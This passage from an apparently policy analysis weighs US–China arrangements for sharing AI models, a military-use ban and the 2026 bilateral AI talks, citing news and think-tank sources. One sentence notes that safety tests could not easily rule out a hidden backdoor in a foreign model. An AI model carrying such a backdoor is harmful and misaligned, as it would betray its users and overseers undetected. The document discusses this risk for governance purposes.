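The limit would also have to cover models that American companies had not released. China could not verify this without inspectors who knew what each company had trained and when. The United States would give up the wide lead that Anthropic recommends, as well as some of its companies' secrets.

Reciprocal access would do more for China's status, because China would be a supplier as well as a customer. MacCarthy suggests that a neutral body could set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors could test American and Chinese models against them. Americans would gain too, since companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models, and Chinese open models reportedly account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter.

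If each country relied on the other's models, each could retaliate against a cut-off, which would make both promises easier to believe. China cannot cut off access to models whose weights it has already published. The export limits it drafted in October 2026 would give it more leverage over future ones. The United States would face stronger competition at home and a greater risk from Chinese software. American defence agencies already ban Chinese models from their systems. Safety tests might show that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but they could not easily rule out a hidden backdoor.

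A ban on military use would mainly reassure the seller. The United States would give up almost nothing if the ban covered only the shared model, and with API access the model's owner could watch for violations. China would give up little as well, because its army can use domestic models. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

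To reassure China, the limit would have to apply to the newer models that American forces use. Washington would then lose some of the military advantage it hopes to gain from AI, and neither side could easily check what the other's forces were doing. Even so, this is the only one of these terms on which the two governments have made any progress.

### The 2026 US–China talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this agreement the most significant result of a modest process. Official talks then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

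| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides agreed about AI |
|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To start a new government dialogue |
| September, Washington | To meet again by November, and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents |
| November, Shenzhen | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

The September agreement described the dialogue as covering both the "risks and benefits" of AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Sharing models could fit under "benefits", but officials have mostly talked about risks. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Even for the incident channel, public statements did not specify who would staff it or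 what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Shenzhen agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans is a broad principle, and Bessent described no means of checking compliance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that the government had curtailed remote access to better ones. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute.

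Public accounts of the talks do not mention any offer of American models or any Chinese request for them. Officials may have discussed the idea privately, but publicly Washington was trying to stop distillation and Beijing was warning its companies about American software.

Trade negotiators were coordinating AI issues on both sides, according to scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, who cited Reuters and expected the dialogue to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. This could still make a bargain easier, because the same officials could exchange access to models for concessions on chips or tariffs. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
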